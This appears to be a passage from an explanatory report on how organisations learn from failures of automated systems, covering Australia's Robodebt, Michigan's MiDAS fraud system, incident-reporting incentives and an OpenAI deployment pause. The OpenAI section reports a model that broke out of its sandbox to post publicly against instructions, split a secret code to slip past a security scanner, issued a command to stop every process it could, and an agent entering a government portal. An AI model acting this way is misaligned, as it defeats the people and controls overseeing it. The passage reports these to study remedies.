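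Later warnings came from the tribunal that heard appeals. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports 431 cases, dating back to 2016, in which the tribunal wasn't satisfied that debts were accurate, because the department had used averaging. In another 114, it accepted averaging in the circumstances. The manager of the department's appeals branch told the Commission that she hadn't read a key ruling, and that her 400 staff couldn't read all 13,000 tribunal decisions a year. That is about 33 each, although the staff had other work. Nobody needed to read them all, because sorting the rulings by reason would have shown the branch the same objection hundreds of times.

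But sorting rulings helps only if somebody wants to know the answer. The Commission thought the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme in early 2017, when its unfairness and probable illegality had become apparent. Instead, the government attacked its critics in the media. *'Compromised' in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* (Neilson, 2023) reports that the Social Services legal team sought advice in September 2017 to justify averaging. The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious* quotes the Commission's view that the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, should at least have formally recommended getting independent legal advice.

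A court ruling finally forced the change. The Federal Court found the Robodebt scheme unlawful in late 2019, and the scheme ended in 2020, according to *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a statement by the Prime Minister of Australia, whose party was in opposition at the time. The government later agreed to a settlement of A$1.2 billion.

Many of the 57 recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) are meant to get evidence to people who can act on it. The Commission recommended that departments share legal advice, that managers respond to feedback from front-line staff, and that senior officials hear about important tribunal decisions. It also recommended publishing the tribunal's first-level rulings on social security when they involve significant points of law or policy, so that outsiders could notice a pattern even if officials ignored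 it.

### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to decide whether people had obtained benefits by fraud. Government Technology reports that MiDAS ran without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015. According to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), it flagged 53,633 cases as fraud in roughly that period.

Many warnings appeared in the agency's records and in the appeals courts. In May 2014, the firm CSG reported that the documents needed to support a claim were often missing for income cases transferred from the old computer system. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that the backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015. According to OPEN MINDS's *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), judges upheld only 8% of the fraud findings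 that people appealed. It also says that in April 2016 the state auditor found the agency hadn't given people proper notice of the accusations, so they couldn't appeal in time.

OPEN MINDS treats the 92% of appeals that went against the Michigan agency as an error rate, the same mistake as in the 90% claim against UnitedHealth. The agency eventually collected better evidence by reviewing 62,784 cases in which nobody had appealed, and the Small Business Association of Michigan reports the results.

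| Who made the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

A reversal may mean that the agency lacked evidence rather than that the person was innocent, but these findings were still unsound, and an investigator's involvement was not enough to prevent them. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an update published partway through the review, reported a similar reversal rate of 47.5% for cases the agency had reviewed that year.

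The agency also gained financially from its errors. Testimony to the Maryland General Assembly describes a windfall that came partly from penalties of 400% of the alleged fraud. The Australian government had a similar incentive with Robodebt, since it wanted budget savings and a false debt looked like money saved. A manager who judged either system by the money it brought in would have mistaken its errors for success.

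Outside pressure forced Michigan to act. The Guardian's *Inside Michigan's faulty unemployment system that hit thousands with fraud* reports that the state scaled the system back after intense media scrutiny and withdrew about 8,500 cases from the courts for review. The Associated Press (2017) reports that in January 2017 a federal judge ordered the state to stop collecting money from people accused of fraud until staff had reviewed each case.

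The agency's software was still unreliable. Michigan Capitol Confidential describes a later state audit that found the fraud program misconfigured in the other direction, with penalties too low about half the time. The agency had ended fully automated accusations, but it evidently still lacked a good way to check the software's calculations.

### OpenAI's pause

A company can act much faster when the people who see the failures can also stop the system. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model that could work on one problem for a very long time. OpenAI let some of its staff use the model, and it behaved in ways that earlier tests hadn't predicted. It was told to post a result only on the company's internal chat, but it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it) and then posted the result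 on a public website. OpenAI soon closed the post, but other people had already copied the method. In another task, the model split a password-like code into two pieces so that a security scanner wouldn't recognise it.

OpenAI paused access and turned these failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. The company then replayed a small set of the earlier situations and reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions and missed only low-severity ones. It restored limited access and says it saw no serious evasion of the safeguards in the following weeks.

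This is close to how the desk should get from an error to a remedy, but the account is OpenAI's own. OpenAI doesn't give the number of incidents, replays or false alarms, and safeguards built from known failures should do well on those failures. One of the "low-severity" misses was a command to shut down every process the model had permission to stop on the machine. It did no harm because it timed out, so the rating may partly reflect luck.

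A company also can't report incidents it doesn't know about. The July account doesn't mention that an OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government portal in June, which the company discovered in a later review. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* said that an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face had made OpenAI's work on monitoring and containment more urgent. This suggests that fixing one deployment wasn't enough to protect the rest, though it doesn't prove that July's repair failed, since other agents may have worked under different safeguards.

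### Why people keep incidents to themselves

An organisation that reports an incident bears most of the cost, while others get most of the benefit. Suppose 20 companies use the same model for customer service, and a fault will cost each of them $1,000. The first company to discover it could warn the other 19 and save them $19,000 in total. If the warning costs that company $5,000 in legal advice and bad publicity, it has a financial reason to stay quiet, even though the warning would leave the group $14,000 better off.

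Li and Zhao warn that employees may hide or tidy up their failures if a permanent record links each one to a name. This can make an organisation think it has nothing left to learn. If each incident has a probability *p* of exposing a fact that the rules overlook, the chance that *T* incidents in a row expose none is (1 − *p*)<sup>*T*</sup>. After 60 incidents in a row that expose none, the desk could be 95% confident that *p* is below about 5%. But that assumes the incidents are independent, the mix of cases stays the same, and staff report what goes wrong. The desk will also see a run of incidents that expose nothing new if supervisors have stopped reporting their most embarrassing mistakes. Li and Zhao suggest considering whether to keep records for learning separate from those for discipline.

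Some sharing happens without the organisation's cooperation. The public AI Incident Database includes a report from The Guardian on MiDAS, so another state planning a similar system could find it. But a database that relies on news coverage will mostly contain failures that became scandals. A legal duty to report would capture more failures and reduce the disadvantage of being the only company to admit a problem. Companies could still avoid looking for incidents they would have to disclose.

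As a cheaper first step, the service desk could rewrite its warranty failures as test questions about invented customers and share them with its provider and other companies that use the same model. The provider and those companies could then check for the fault without learning who had complained or which supervisor had approved the reply.
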